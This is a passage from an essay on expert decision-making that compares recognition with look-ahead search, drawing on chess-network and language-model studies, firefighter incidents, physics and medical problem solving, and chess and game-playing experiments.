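|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% | 79% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 68% | 85% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97% | 30% | 40% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96% | 23% | 52% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights | 90% | 2% | 4% |

The rows aren't equally difficult. A puzzle usually has only one good move, whereas an opening has several, so the network can play a good opening move that isn't Stockfish's first choice. The network had clearly learned rules that apply beyond its training data, since it still made mostly legal moves on the boards full of knights, but those moves were almost never good.

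The shuffled positions come from Chess960, which rearranges the pieces on the back row. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. But against the people and programs on Lichess, its rating was about the same in both, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, while human opponents also rely on memorised openings and patterns. This would explain why the network lost ground to Stockfish in Chess960 but not to people.

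They also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black must win by capturing every white piece instead of by checkmate. This comes close to testing a change of goal, and the network came last. It won some games as Black, more than it won as White, but these wins don't show that it adapted to the new objective. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, and the network had no input that could indicate the change. A game in which players try to lose their pieces would be a better test.

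Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, because its objective is checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants. So a program that searches for ways to reach a goal can also fail the test if nobody can change the goal. But a programmer can give a search program a new objective and keep its search, whereas the network has no separate objective to replace.

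Language models show a similar decline on unfamiliar boards. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave models released between March 2023 and February 2026 three sets of 500 positions. The first set came from well-known openings, the second from ten random moves by each side, and the third from scattering pieces at random, much like the boards on which Chase and Simon's chess masters lost their advantage in recall.

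Without extended reasoning, the models played no better on the scattered boards than a program that picks legal moves at random. This is partly because Pleiss and colleagues counted illegal moves as losses, and the models made many more of them on these boards. Letting a model reason before it answered improved its play, as we would expect if the extra computation partly made up for missing knowledge. But the relative gain per unit of reasoning was smaller on unfamiliar boards, so the reasoning probably also relied on stored patterns.

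### What each version predicts

The most serious objection to the relocation thesis is that, in its broadest form, no observation could count against it. If an expert deliberates, that counts as search, and if the expert doesn't, the search must have happened in training, in a teacher's mind or during evolution.

The thesis becomes testable if its defenders say in advance where the search went:

| Where the search went | What should make performance worse | What would count against it |
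|---|---|---|
| Past learning | A new goal, or a situation unlike those in training | An immediate, correct switch to an unpractised goal |
| Reading the situation | Missing or misleading cues | Novices who get the expert's diagnosis but still choose much worse actions |
| Mental simulation | Too little time or attention to imagine the outcome | Equally good choices when people can't think ahead |
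| Trial and correction | No feedback, or a first mistake that nobody can undo | Success at the first attempt without feedback |
| Other people and procedures | Loss of the adviser, manual or training | A good solution that no one else had worked out |

Particular versions have already failed some of these tests. The outfielders who turn their backs on a long hit and run to where it will land aren't correcting their path by watching the ball. The commander who used a ladder belt to rescue the woman on the overpass had never used one that way, so past learning could supply the parts of the solution but not the whole. Jenner and colleagues' experiment could also have failed, if changing the values for the future move's square had mattered no more than changing those for other squares.

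An expert may use several of these methods, but a defender of the thesis can't switch from one to another each time a prediction fails. The methods also require different amounts of preparation. Barnett and Gillen's argument that preparing for every obstacle is too demanding counts against storing all the answers in past learning, but not against mental simulation, which happens only when a problem comes up.

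### Whose goal the search served

Even if every fast response began as a search directed at a goal, the person or machine that responds may never have had that goal. Evolution can select a reflex, and a teacher can drill a routine, without the organism or pupil ever having the goal that explains why the response works.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned its skill from the results of Stockfish's search, but it still needed the engine to finish some won games. Stockfish can tell a checkmate in three moves from one in five, but the training data recorded both as a 100 per cent chance of winning. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network therefore sometimes switched between ways of winning without ever giving checkmate, and could end up with a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all scored above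 99 per cent.

A network trained instead on the number of moves to checkmate would probably finish its games, but only because it had stored more results from a search for checkmate. If someone then wanted it to avoid checkmate and capture all the pawns, it would still need new training.

A stronger reply is that training on a search can put look-ahead inside the learner, as it seems to have done in Leela. But look-ahead alone isn't a represented goal. In 97 per cent of the puzzles where Leela's network abandoned the right move, the part of the network that predicts who will win rated that move above the one the network chose. The network had a better estimate of the outcome but didn't use it to choose. Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's play by changing its internal values. This resembles a goal-change test, but they changed how much weight the network gave to threats, not what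 counted as winning. A full test would have to make the network play for a different result without retraining, and none of these chess studies attempted that.

For the relocation thesis to support the claim that new problems require a represented goal, the expert must do some of the search while acting and use the goal to do it. Mental simulation is the clearest example of this kind of search. The naval officers seldom used it, but under Klein's model they would have done so mostly when they weren't sure that the first option would work.

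## Whether recognition holds up when the situation is new

If an expert's quick response is the stored result of past learning, it should fail in situations that learning didn't cover. Most incidents in the 1985 firefighting study can't test this, because the officers had been to many similar fires. The exception is the fire at the oil pumping station in the American Midwest. Two officers described it to Klein and colleagues, who counted it as three incidents over roughly three days.

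### The pumping-station fire

The fire started on Christmas Eve, with a wind chill of −40 degrees. A storage tank ruptured, and a wave of burning crude oil crossed the highway and engulfed a second tank, which held 96,000 barrels. The site had about 20 tanks, no hydrants and very little foam. Crews came from six small towns. They wore masks against the cold, so they couldn't easily tell who was in command.

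The chiefs did recognise parts of the problem. They knew that oil fires need foam, and ordered some from a nearby oil company. They also blocked a drainage ditch with salt and gravel, so that leaking oil couldn't carry the fire to a railway and a chemical plant. But nobody recognised the situation as a whole, and Klein and colleagues write that the chiefs were "reduced to the level of novices".

The chiefs therefore had to work out a plan. They decided to split the fire at the highway by putting out the burning rim of the second tank. They needed to get foam onto the rim, but fallen power lines blocked the way, so they first had to get the power company to cut the electricity. The captain in charge didn't have the company's radio frequency, so he sent the request through another department. This is means-ends search, in which each obstacle produces a new subgoal.

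The plan failed because the trucks had to stay on the highway, too far from the tank, and the wind broke up the foam. The next day the crews had steel pipes made to hook over the side of the tank, but the heat destroyed the foam. After two days of failed attempts, the chiefs spent the third day just planning.

Outside help also failed at first. The first team of experts came from a subsidiary of the pipeline company. By the fire chiefs' account, they boasted of their courage, discovered that their truck needed fuel, and gave up when their equipment froze. Two men from another company then arrived at four in the morning and knew at once what to do and where to get the equipment. The crews contained the fire after seven days, using much more foam and a 3,700-foot line that brought water from a pond.

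The officers' decisions at this fire differed sharply from those in the other incidents:

| How the officer reached the decision | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a prototype or remembered case | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Consciously compared options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Constructed a new option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |
| Total | 22 | 134 |

Officers compared options or constructed a new one at 12 of the 22 decision points here, and at 17 of the 134 elsewhere. Nine of the 22 decisions took more than five minutes, while none of the 134 did. The six of the 22 that took less than a minute were all prototype matches.

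This is evidence that recognition fails in a new kind of situation, and that people then turn to more explicit search. But searching didn't solve the chiefs' problem. They knew exactly what outcome they wanted, which Barnett and Gillen consider essential for overcoming new obstacles, but they couldn't predict how the foam would behave in that wind and heat. The men who succeeded had experience with fires this large.

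The comparison has several weaknesses. It rests on one fire, and the officers nearly always deliberated in groups. A group that has to agree will discuss options even if some of its members have already recognised what to do. The report's figures are also inconsistent. Its text puts deliberated decisions at this fire at roughly 59 per cent, which would be 13 of the 22, but its table lists eight, or 12 counting the constructed options.

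The officers at the pumping station also had more time. On a four-point scale of time pressure, Klein and colleagues put 19 of the 22 decisions there in the lower two levels, compared with 42 of the other 134. Among decisions at the second level, where officers perhaps had minutes to decide, prototype matches account for 7 of 16 at the pumping station (44 per cent) and 33 of 40 elsewhere (83 per cent). Time pressure therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference, although group discussion still might.

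### A house that was too hot and too quiet

In another incident, a captain led a crew onto the first floor of a burning house. They sprayed water on flames in an adjoining room, but the flames kept returning and the room stayed unusually hot. It was also strangely quiet, which the captain noticed because he always left the ear flaps of his mask open. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within about a minute after they left. The main fire was in the basement, directly below where they had been standing.

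Klein and colleagues think the captain noticed a mismatch, though he credited a "sixth sense". The fire's heat, noise and response to water didn't fit the pattern he knew from earlier fires. This was one of three decision points in the study where the officer acted because the situation failed to match a familiar pattern, rather than because it matched one.

An expert can tell from a mismatch that something is wrong without knowing the cause. The captain didn't need to know the cause, because leaving the building is a good response to many different dangers. Retreat also helped at the pumping station. When the original fire began to boil up, the captain in charge there pulled everyone back and nobody was seriously injured, but retreating couldn't put the fire out.

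A basement fire is a familiar kind of situation for a firefighter. The captain mistook one familiar kind of fire for another, and the mistake showed because the fire didn't behave as he expected. In a new kind of situation, an expert may have no firm expectations for events to contradict. We also don't know how often officers feel uneasy and withdraw unnecessarily, or feel no unease before a floor collapses. The interview took place ten years after the fire, and the captain chose the incident knowing how it had ended.

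### Working forwards and backwards

Physics problems make it easier to compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks because researchers can see the order in which people use equations. For example, a problem might be to find the final speed of a block that starts from rest and slides 10 metres down a frictionless 30-degree slope.

A solver can work forwards from the known quantities:

1. The acceleration is *a* = *g* sin 30° = 9.8 × 0.5 = 4.9 metres per second squared.
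2. The speed is therefore *v* = √(2 × 4.9 × 10), or about 9.9 metres per second.

Another solver might work backwards from the unknown speed. This person writes down *v*² = 2*ad*, where *d* is the distance, and notices that *a* is also unknown. Finding *a* becomes a subgoal, which leads the solver to the equation for the slope. Both solvers use the same two equations, but only the second chooses them by asking what the goal requires.

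In 1980 Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon described an expert who usually worked forwards from the given quantities and a novice who worked backwards. The expert solved the problems in less than a quarter of the time the novice took. *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) presents two computer models, one of more competent solvers and one of less competent ones. The models chose principles by different strategies, and the more competent one applied each principle more automatically. They accounted well for the order in which people used principles in problems about motion and force.

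Working forwards is efficient only if the solver can tell which quantities will be useful. On an easy problem, an expert recognises the type and knows that finding the acceleration will lead to the speed. On a hard problem, the expert might calculate many quantities that don't help. Researchers have found that physicists tend to start from the goal on hard problems, as novices do on easy ones.

The contrast may be less sharp than these early studies suggested. *Acquiring Expertise in Science* limits the claim that experts reason forwards and novices backwards to "at least some domains". Even in physics, Priest and Lindsay's 1992 study of larger groups found that novices worked forwards about as much as experts did. The difference was that experts were better at planning a whole solution in advance.

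Vimla Patel and Guy Groen found a similar pattern in medicine. In 1986 they asked seven cardiologists to read a description of a patient with an infection of the heart lining and explain what was wrong. Four made the right diagnosis, and their explanations used only forward reasoning, from the symptoms to the disease. The other three got it wrong, and they also reasoned backwards from a suspected disease to the symptoms it would explain. Patel and Groen later found, in work with José Arocha, that doctors also reasoned backwards when a case had loose ends, such as a symptom that didn't fit the main diagnosis.

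However, a doctor's explanation may not follow the steps that led to the diagnosis. A doctor who considered and rejected three diseases could still explain the fourth as if it followed directly from the symptoms. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how well the doctors' knowledge fitted the case than about whether they searched through alternatives.

The easy physics problems and the ordinary medical cases were new instances of known kinds, while the harder ones usually combined known parts in a new way. A physicist facing a hard mechanics problem still knows Newton's laws, and a doctor puzzled by an extra symptom still knows what it often means. The change in how they worked on the harder ones therefore shows that experts may turn to goal-directed search well before they reach a new kind of situation.

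### Experts outside their specialty

In a pilot study reported in *How do experts solve unfamiliar problems*, the psychologist Jan Maarten Schraagen (1989) asked 11 people to design an experiment on whether drinkers can identify brands of cola by taste. Five were experienced researchers, none of whom had worked on taste, and six were novices. Out of 71 points that a good design might cover, the researchers mentioned an average of 17, compared with eight for the novices.

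The main study separated knowledge of taste from general skill at designing experiments. Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, described a cola manufacturer who had received complaints and wanted to know exactly what people taste when they drink the product. Nineteen people thought aloud as they designed a study for the manufacturer. They included four specialists in taste and the other senses, and three "outside experts", who had at least ten years' experience of designing experiments on other subjects. The rest were students:

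| | Undergraduates | Graduate students | Outside experts | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 9 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average time in minutes | 5 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Designs proposed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Uses of mental simulation | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The outside experts worked in much the same order as the specialists. They made sure they understood the question, chose a general type of experiment, filled in the details, and looked for influences that could spoil the result. They moved back and forth between neighbouring stages more often than the specialists did. Schraagen couldn't statistically distinguish the order in which the undergraduates moved between stages from a nearly random one.

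Recognition still helped the outside experts, but at a more abstract level. One had recently studied how people perceive highways, using a method that maps how similar things seem to each other. He saw that the same method could map colas among other soft drinks. Many of the undergraduates thought of the Pepsi Challenge, a television advertisement in which people chose the cola they preferred. The advertisement resembled the problem on the surface but was misleading, because the manufacturer wanted to know what people taste, not what they like.

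The outside experts used mental simulation to fill the gaps in their knowledge. One imagined giving a participant a drink, then another, and realised that the taste of the first might affect the second. He suggested a piece of bread, a pause or a neutral drink in between, but didn't know which would work best. The specialists already knew how to deal with such problems, so they seldom needed to imagine the procedure. The undergraduates seldom imagined it either, probably because they knew too little about experiments to see what might go wrong.

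These figures suggest that people look ahead most when they have some relevant knowledge but no ready answer. This may also explain why the chiefs at the pumping station struggled so much. They had time to imagine the effects of a plan but didn't know enough about fires of that size to predict them.

But the mental simulation figures come from very small groups, and one person coded all the transcripts. Schraagen also counted a simulation only when someone interrupted a description of the procedure to bring in a principle of good design. A specialist who imagined the procedure and applied the principle without mentioning it would not have been counted. Schunn and Anderson's *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (1999), citing the journal version of the study, describes mental simulation as something the specialists and the outside experts had in common.

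In that version, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993) reported that the outside experts' designs were considerably worse than the specialists'. Schraagen concluded that the outside experts' reasoning kept its form but was poorer in content. According to Schunn and Anderson, other specialists rated the designs, and the outside experts' designs were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. Schunn and Anderson add that the participants never saw any results. The outside experts might have improved their designs considerably after a first trial.

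Schunn and Anderson gave their own participants such feedback. They asked four memory researchers, six psychologists from other fields and 30 undergraduates to find out why people remember things better when more time passes between repetitions. A computer program simulated the results of each experiment, so participants could use them to design the next one. Schunn and Anderson concluded that psychologists from different fields share many general research skills, and that even bright undergraduates lack many of them.

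An earlier study by Voss and colleagues varied people's distance from a problem even more. It asked people to imagine that they ran Soviet agriculture and had to raise crop production. According to Schunn and Anderson, specialists on the Soviet Union and political scientists who studied other regions both spent a long time working out what the problem was and proposed a few general solutions, but only the specialists backed their solutions with long chains of argument. Expert chemists did no better than undergraduates.

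For the outside psychologists and political scientists, the problem was a new combination of known parts, because they knew the method but not the subject. For the chemists it was closer to a new kind of situation, and their expertise gave them no visible advantage. These studies suggest that expertise helps gradually less as problems become less familiar, and that experts keep their way of organising the work even after the quality of their answers declines.

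### A familiar solution that blocks a better one

Recognition can also fail when a situation looks familiar. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave chess players a position with two forced checkmates and asked for the shortest solution. One checkmate was a well-known pattern that took five moves, and the other was less familiar but took only three. Many strong players found the familiar one and then missed the shorter one.

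The players were strong enough to find the shorter solution, a three-move checkmate. Players of the same strength found it when the researchers changed the position slightly so that the familiar pattern no longer worked. In the original position, players said they were looking for something better, but eye-tracking showed that they kept looking back at the squares involved in the familiar pattern.

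In related experiments, experts performed about three standard deviations below their normal level when a familiar solution was present. The effect was weaker in stronger players. So expertise made players more flexible overall, but even those who knew many patterns could still be misled by one that almost fitted.

The position was only a new instance of a known kind. In a real game the mistake would matter little, because both solutions win. A commander who accepts the first workable option likewise loses little by missing a slightly better one. Missing the better option is more serious if the familiar action works but does needless damage, or if it only seems to work.

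The experiment also complicates the argument that a represented goal makes people flexible. The players knew they had to find the shortest solution, and they could easily tell that three moves are fewer than five. They failed because the familiar pattern kept drawing their attention, so they never found the shorter solution to compare with the goal.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Klein has spent much of his career encouraging people to rely on expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing how intuition goes wrong. When they compared their views in 2009, they expected to disagree about many things but mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition:

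- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs with a stable connection to what happens next.
- The person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still be uncertain, so a poker player can learn to recognise good bets and still lose many of them. But experience doesn't help where no valid cues exist. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting events in the distant future.

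Feedback can also teach people the wrong thing. For example, an early twentieth-century physician often felt that a particular patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the infection himself. When the patients fell ill, his intuition seemed to be confirmed.

The two conditions help explain what went wrong at the pumping station. Large oil fires have regularities, since the men from the specialist company had learned them, but the local chiefs failed the second condition because they had never had the opportunity to do so. Calling in someone who met that condition was a good solution. Someone forecasting world politics decades ahead fails the first condition, so there is no better-informed expert to call.

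Kahneman and Klein give a similar example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have lost some of their heat shielding. The building still follows the laws of physics, but the firefighters haven't learned how it will behave. Any intuition they have about how long the building will stand can be right only by luck.

The danger is that an intuition may come to mind anyway. Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it rests on skill, so confidence is a poor guide. The first outside team at the pumping station was very confident. It is safer to ask whether the environment has regularities and whether the person has had a chance to learn them.

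People can apply this test too broadly, because expertise often covers only some of the tasks in a job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, but some of the signs they used were the opposite of those in adults. A nurse with long experience of adult patients might therefore mistake a sick baby for a healthy one and feel as sure as usual.

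Kahneman and Klein also say that real experts can often tell when a case fits no familiar category. Some physicians notice this, much as the captain noticed that the house fire was behaving strangely, and then deliberately search for the diagnosis. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence, because an expert can learn to notice that a patient or a fire looks wrong, but it is much harder to notice that one's own judgment has come from an unreliable source. The captain could feel the heat and notice the quiet, but the nurse from the adult ward might see nothing wrong.

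### Experts who adapt

Other researchers hold that some experts cope well with new problems. In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive ones. Routine experts are fast and accurate as long as their tasks stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can change them or invent new ones.

Many cakes rise because baking soda reacts with the acid in buttermilk. Without buttermilk, a cook who has only memorised the recipe is stuck, but one who knows about this reaction can use milk mixed with lemon juice instead, even if no recipe has suggested it.

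Hatano and Inagaki thought people are more likely to become adaptive experts if their work varies, if they can experiment without worrying too much about the immediate result, and if those around them value understanding. Hatano's skilled abacus users were closer to routine experts. They calculated extremely quickly, but this gave them little insight into why the methods worked. In contrast, Inagaki found that young children who had raised goldfish made more sensible predictions about how a frog would behave and grow, seemingly by reasoning from what they knew about goldfish.

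In 2002, Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski gave unfamiliar problems about running restaurants to restaurant managers, business consultants and undergraduates who hadn't studied business. The consultants had no experience running restaurants but had advised many kinds of company. They did better than the managers, which Barnett and Koslowski attributed to the consultants' better theoretical understanding of business.

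This result seems to contradict Schraagen's, in which the specialists did better than the outsiders. But his specialists had spent at least ten years designing experiments about taste and the other senses, so the cola problem was close to their normal work. The restaurant problems were unlike those the managers usually handled. Experience of a subject may therefore matter more for familiar problems, and varied experience for unfamiliar ones. The consultants might also have already been better problem solvers than the managers before they chose their careers.

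If we define an adaptive expert as someone who does well on new problems, we can't then explain that success by calling the person an adaptive expert. Hambrick (1998) quotes a similar warning from Larkin, McDermott and the two Simons, who thought that words such as "talent" and "intuition" often name superior skill without explaining it. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure understanding or variety of experience separately from performance on the new problem, as Barnett and Koslowski tried to do. A 2014 review by Katerina Bohle Carbonell and colleagues focused on how researchers define and measure adaptive expertise, which shows that neither question was settled nearly thirty years after Hatano and Inagaki's paper.

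The evidence for adaptive experts comes mainly from situations that combine familiar parts in new ways. The consultants were new to managing a restaurant, but they already knew about costs, staff and competitors. A frog shares many needs with a goldfish. Neither study put people in the position of the chiefs at the pumping station, who had no similar case to start from and couldn't predict the effects of their actions.

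Adaptive experts might succeed on these problems in more than one way. The consultants may have recognised a restaurant's troubles as a type they had seen in other businesses, as the psychologist did when he linked colas to highways. That would be recognition extended to more abstract patterns. Or they may have looked ahead, working out what each change would do to the restaurant's costs and customers. We can't tell which they did from a score for the quality of the final answer.

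## How far experts look ahead

Board games make it easier to tell whether someone recognised an answer or worked it out. Researchers can ask a player for a move after a few seconds and again after a few minutes, then use a chess program to score both moves.

### What the early chess studies measured

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began this research in the 1940s by asking chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, report that this test showed no differences between stronger and weaker players. But the best players seemed to grasp positions sooner. De Groot thought the world champion understood a position better after five seconds than a candidate master did after 15 minutes.

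De Groot then asked players to memorise positions and rebuild them, and the stronger players placed more pieces correctly. Chase and Simon found that masters lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. In 1973 they proposed that players remember a board as "chunks", small familiar patterns of pieces.

These studies are limited evidence that chess masters rely on recognition instead of search, though they are often cited for that claim. Thinking aloud reveals only the search that a player can put into words, and players in the memory tests weren't asked to choose a move. Knowing many patterns might bring a good move to mind at once, or it might help a player keep track of the pieces while calculating several moves ahead.

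Later research has not settled the matter. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, cite classic studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8. Some researchers have tried to disrupt search but not recognition by making people play under time pressure or while counting backwards. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that these conditions affected experts more than novices, which suggests that the experts had been relying on search. They also mention a compromise view that novices become experts by searching better, and experts become grandmasters by recognizing more.

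### The quality of the first option

Klein's claim that experienced people think of a workable option first is easier to test. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) had skilled players' moves rated for quality and concluded that the players tended to think of their strongest moves first.

In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) studied the same question in handball, where an attacker has only a moment to decide what to do with the ball. They proposed the take-the-first heuristic, in which a person generates a few options, starting with the one that best fits the situation, and usually picks the first. Experienced players stopped after three or four options and chose the first more than 60 per cent of the time.

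In another handball study, *When to blink and when to think*, 54 players in a laboratory made choices about attacks. Those who preferred intuitive decisions chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also the more intuitive players, so skill might explain both the preference and the better choices.

Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, compared first thoughts with considered ones in chess. They gave 34 players four positions, and for each position the players did the following:

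1. Write down the best move within 15 seconds.
2. Take another 45 seconds to list other moves worth considering.
3. Calculate for four more minutes, then keep the original move or change it.

Two grandmasters, with help from the chess program Stockfish, rated the moves from 1 (a blunder) to 5 (the best move):

| Group | Players | Average chess rating | Average move quality | Moves listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
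| Advanced players | 10 | 1,659 | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| Experts | 14 | 2,227 | 3.26 | 3.04 |
| Masters | 10 | 2,506 | 3.75 | 3.58 |

The masters' first moves were better than their second and third, as the take-the-first heuristic predicts. In the other two groups, the order made no detectable difference. Extra time raised the average quality of all the moves from 3.05 to 3.36, but the gain came from the two weaker groups, since the masters' moves were as good without it.

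This is some of the best evidence that recognition can be enough for very strong players. The masters' average was well below 5, so they had room to improve with extra time but didn't. But the study had only ten masters and four positions, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they gained from extra time (p = 0.07). Medvegy and colleagues had also expected masters to think of fewer moves than the others, but the masters listed slightly more, though not significantly so.

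Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 weaker players, whose official ratings averaged below 2,000. The players' first moves were not significantly better than their later ones, and they kept the first move 37 per cent of the time. They listed two or three moves on average, so choosing among them at random would have given about the same rate. Within this group, too, stronger players tended to list more moves.

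Raab and colleagues conclude that the first option becomes reliably better than later ones only at higher levels of skill. Their figures suggest that players chose better moves when they had more time, although they write that the intuitive choices were no worse than the considered ones. The average expert rating was 2.32 for the quick moves and 2.93 for the moves made with more time, and Stockfish's scores also improved.

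### What more time adds

The strongest evidence for deliberation comes from a 2012 experiment by Jerad Moxley and colleagues. They gave chess players tactical problems with a clear best move, and compared the first move each player mentioned with the move they chose after up to five minutes. Experts and weaker players both chose better moves with the extra time, on easy and hard problems alike. The eSchool News article *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) contrasted the result with Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink*, which suggests that trusting intuition sometimes works better than thinking a decision through.

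This result only partly conflicts with the one for masters. Medvegy and colleagues point out that Moxley's experts had an average rating of 2,194, close to that of the middle group in their own study, which also gained from more time. Masters rated around 2,500 may know enough patterns to do without the extra time, at least in some positions.

The type of position matters too. In a tactical position, a player has to find a specific sequence of moves that works immediately, while a strategic position calls for a longer-term plan. In one of the tactical positions that Medvegy's and Raab's teams both used, Stockfish's evaluation put White 1.6 pawns ahead after the best move, but 1.1 pawns behind after the next best move that anyone chose. In one of the strategic positions, only half a pawn separated the best move from the next two. A player who doesn't calculate therefore risks much more in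 the tactical position. In Medvegy's study, extra time significantly improved moves only in tactical positions.

Thinking longer can improve a player's moves even if fast moves are better on average, because players may move fast when they already know what to do. Neuroscience News describes a study of real games in which faster chess decisions were better on average, even after the researchers allowed for the complexity of the position and for time pressure. Suppose a player recognises a move in 80 positions and plays it within seconds, with 90 per cent success. In another 20 positions the player recognises nothing, and two minutes' thought raises the chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent. The fast moves are still better on average, even though thinking improved the player's chances in the 20 unfamiliar positions.

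Strong players also seem to know when thinking is worthwhile. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used Stockfish to estimate how much a player could gain in each position by calculating further. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues' description of the analysis, which covered 12.5 million online games, players spent more time on positions where planning helped more, and stronger players did this to a greater extent.

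### Inferring depth from choices

These experiments show that thinking longer can help, but not how many moves ahead people look. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) tried to work out that number from the moves people made in a simpler game than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

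They built a computer model that plays the game in a human way. It scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line with a gap, and then looks ahead from the most promising moves. For example:

1. Black has two possible moves, which lead to positions that the model scores at 2.3 and 1.8 for Black. The first looks better.
2. The model considers three replies to the first move, which lead to scores of 5.2, 4.8 and 0.3.
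3. White will pick the reply that is worst for Black, so the first move is really worth only 0.3.
4. The second move, at 1.8, now looks better, so the model examines the replies to that one next.

A player who doesn't consider White's reply will tend to choose the first move, and one who does will tend to choose the second. Anyone can make a mistake on a single move, so researchers use many moves to find the settings that make the model play most like a particular person. These settings include how much the model searches, how often it overlooks a pattern and how much weight it gives to each pattern. The person's estimated planning depth is the length of the best line of play that the model finds with those settings.

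Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents over five sessions. The players' estimated planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or roughly one move in total. Their rating rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63 per cent against someone at their original level. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They found a similar increase in depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app, about one move per 100 games.

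The model also predicted, to some extent, how long people took over each move and which squares they looked at. When people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated depth increased with the time allowed, as it should if it reflects real calculation. However, they didn't play any better with more time, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

### How the estimate could be wrong

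A player might know a pattern that isn't in the model. Suppose someone has learned that a certain arrangement of pieces usually wins four moves later. That person can choose the right move by recognition, while the model can find it only by searching four moves ahead. Better recognition would then look like deeper planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that they could distinguish planning depth from the weights on patterns already in the model, and their main result held in several versions of the model. But they accept that they can't rule out patterns they haven't thought of.

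Later work shows that the planning model misses some regularities in how people play. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on almost 11 million games to predict people's next moves. The best network predicted moves better than the planning model did, so the researchers looked at where the two differed and added to the planning model. One addition, which they call defensive weighting, closed only about a tenth of the gap. The rest of the gap could involve patterns, habits or a different kind of search.

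The absolute estimates of depth are less reliable than the finding that depth increases with experience. The model estimates that people look four to six moves ahead, more than they report. One reason is that the model often keeps searching when further search is unlikely to change its choice, while people tend to stop. When van Opheusden and colleagues made the model stop earlier, its estimates were lower but still increased with experience.

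"Expertise" also covers different amounts of experience here. The players in these experiments improved over five sessions or 100 games, whereas the fire officers had at least 12 years' experience. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that players searched more deeply as they improved, but describe the game as relatively simple. Chess has many more patterns to learn, so recognition may account for more of the improvement there.

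Researchers can also study planning depth by designing problems that require a known amount of it. Eluchans and colleagues gave people a phone game in which they traced a path across a grid, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem worked on some grids, but on others it led to a dead end, and people had to plan for up to eight gems at once. The researchers compared the path people took before they first turned back with the paths of eight computer planners, which considered between one and eight gems at a time.

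On each type of problem, people best matched a planner that looked only as far ahead as the solution required. This is partly inevitable on the hard problems, because anyone who succeeds at once must resemble a planner that can succeed. The easy problems are more informative, because people could have planned further and seemingly didn't. So an expert who looks only one step ahead on a routine task may still be able to look further.

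### People playing a game for the first time

Someone who has never played a game has no stored moves for it. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how more than 1,000 people handled this lack. The participants were not chosen for skill at games, and almost all the games were new to them, so the results describe beginners rather than experts.

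The researchers made 121 two-player games by varying the rules of tic-tac-toe, including the size of the board and the number of pieces in a row needed to win. In some games diagonal lines didn't count, or the second player could place two pieces on the first turn, or completing a line meant losing. One group judged how the games were likely to turn out without playing them. Another 302 people played some of the games against each other, once each, and a third group watched recorded games and predicted the next move.

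Collins and colleagues compared these people with a model they call the Intuitive Gamer, which looks only one step ahead. For each possible move, it adds up three scores:

value = 2ⁿ + 2ᵐ + 2¹⁻ᵈ

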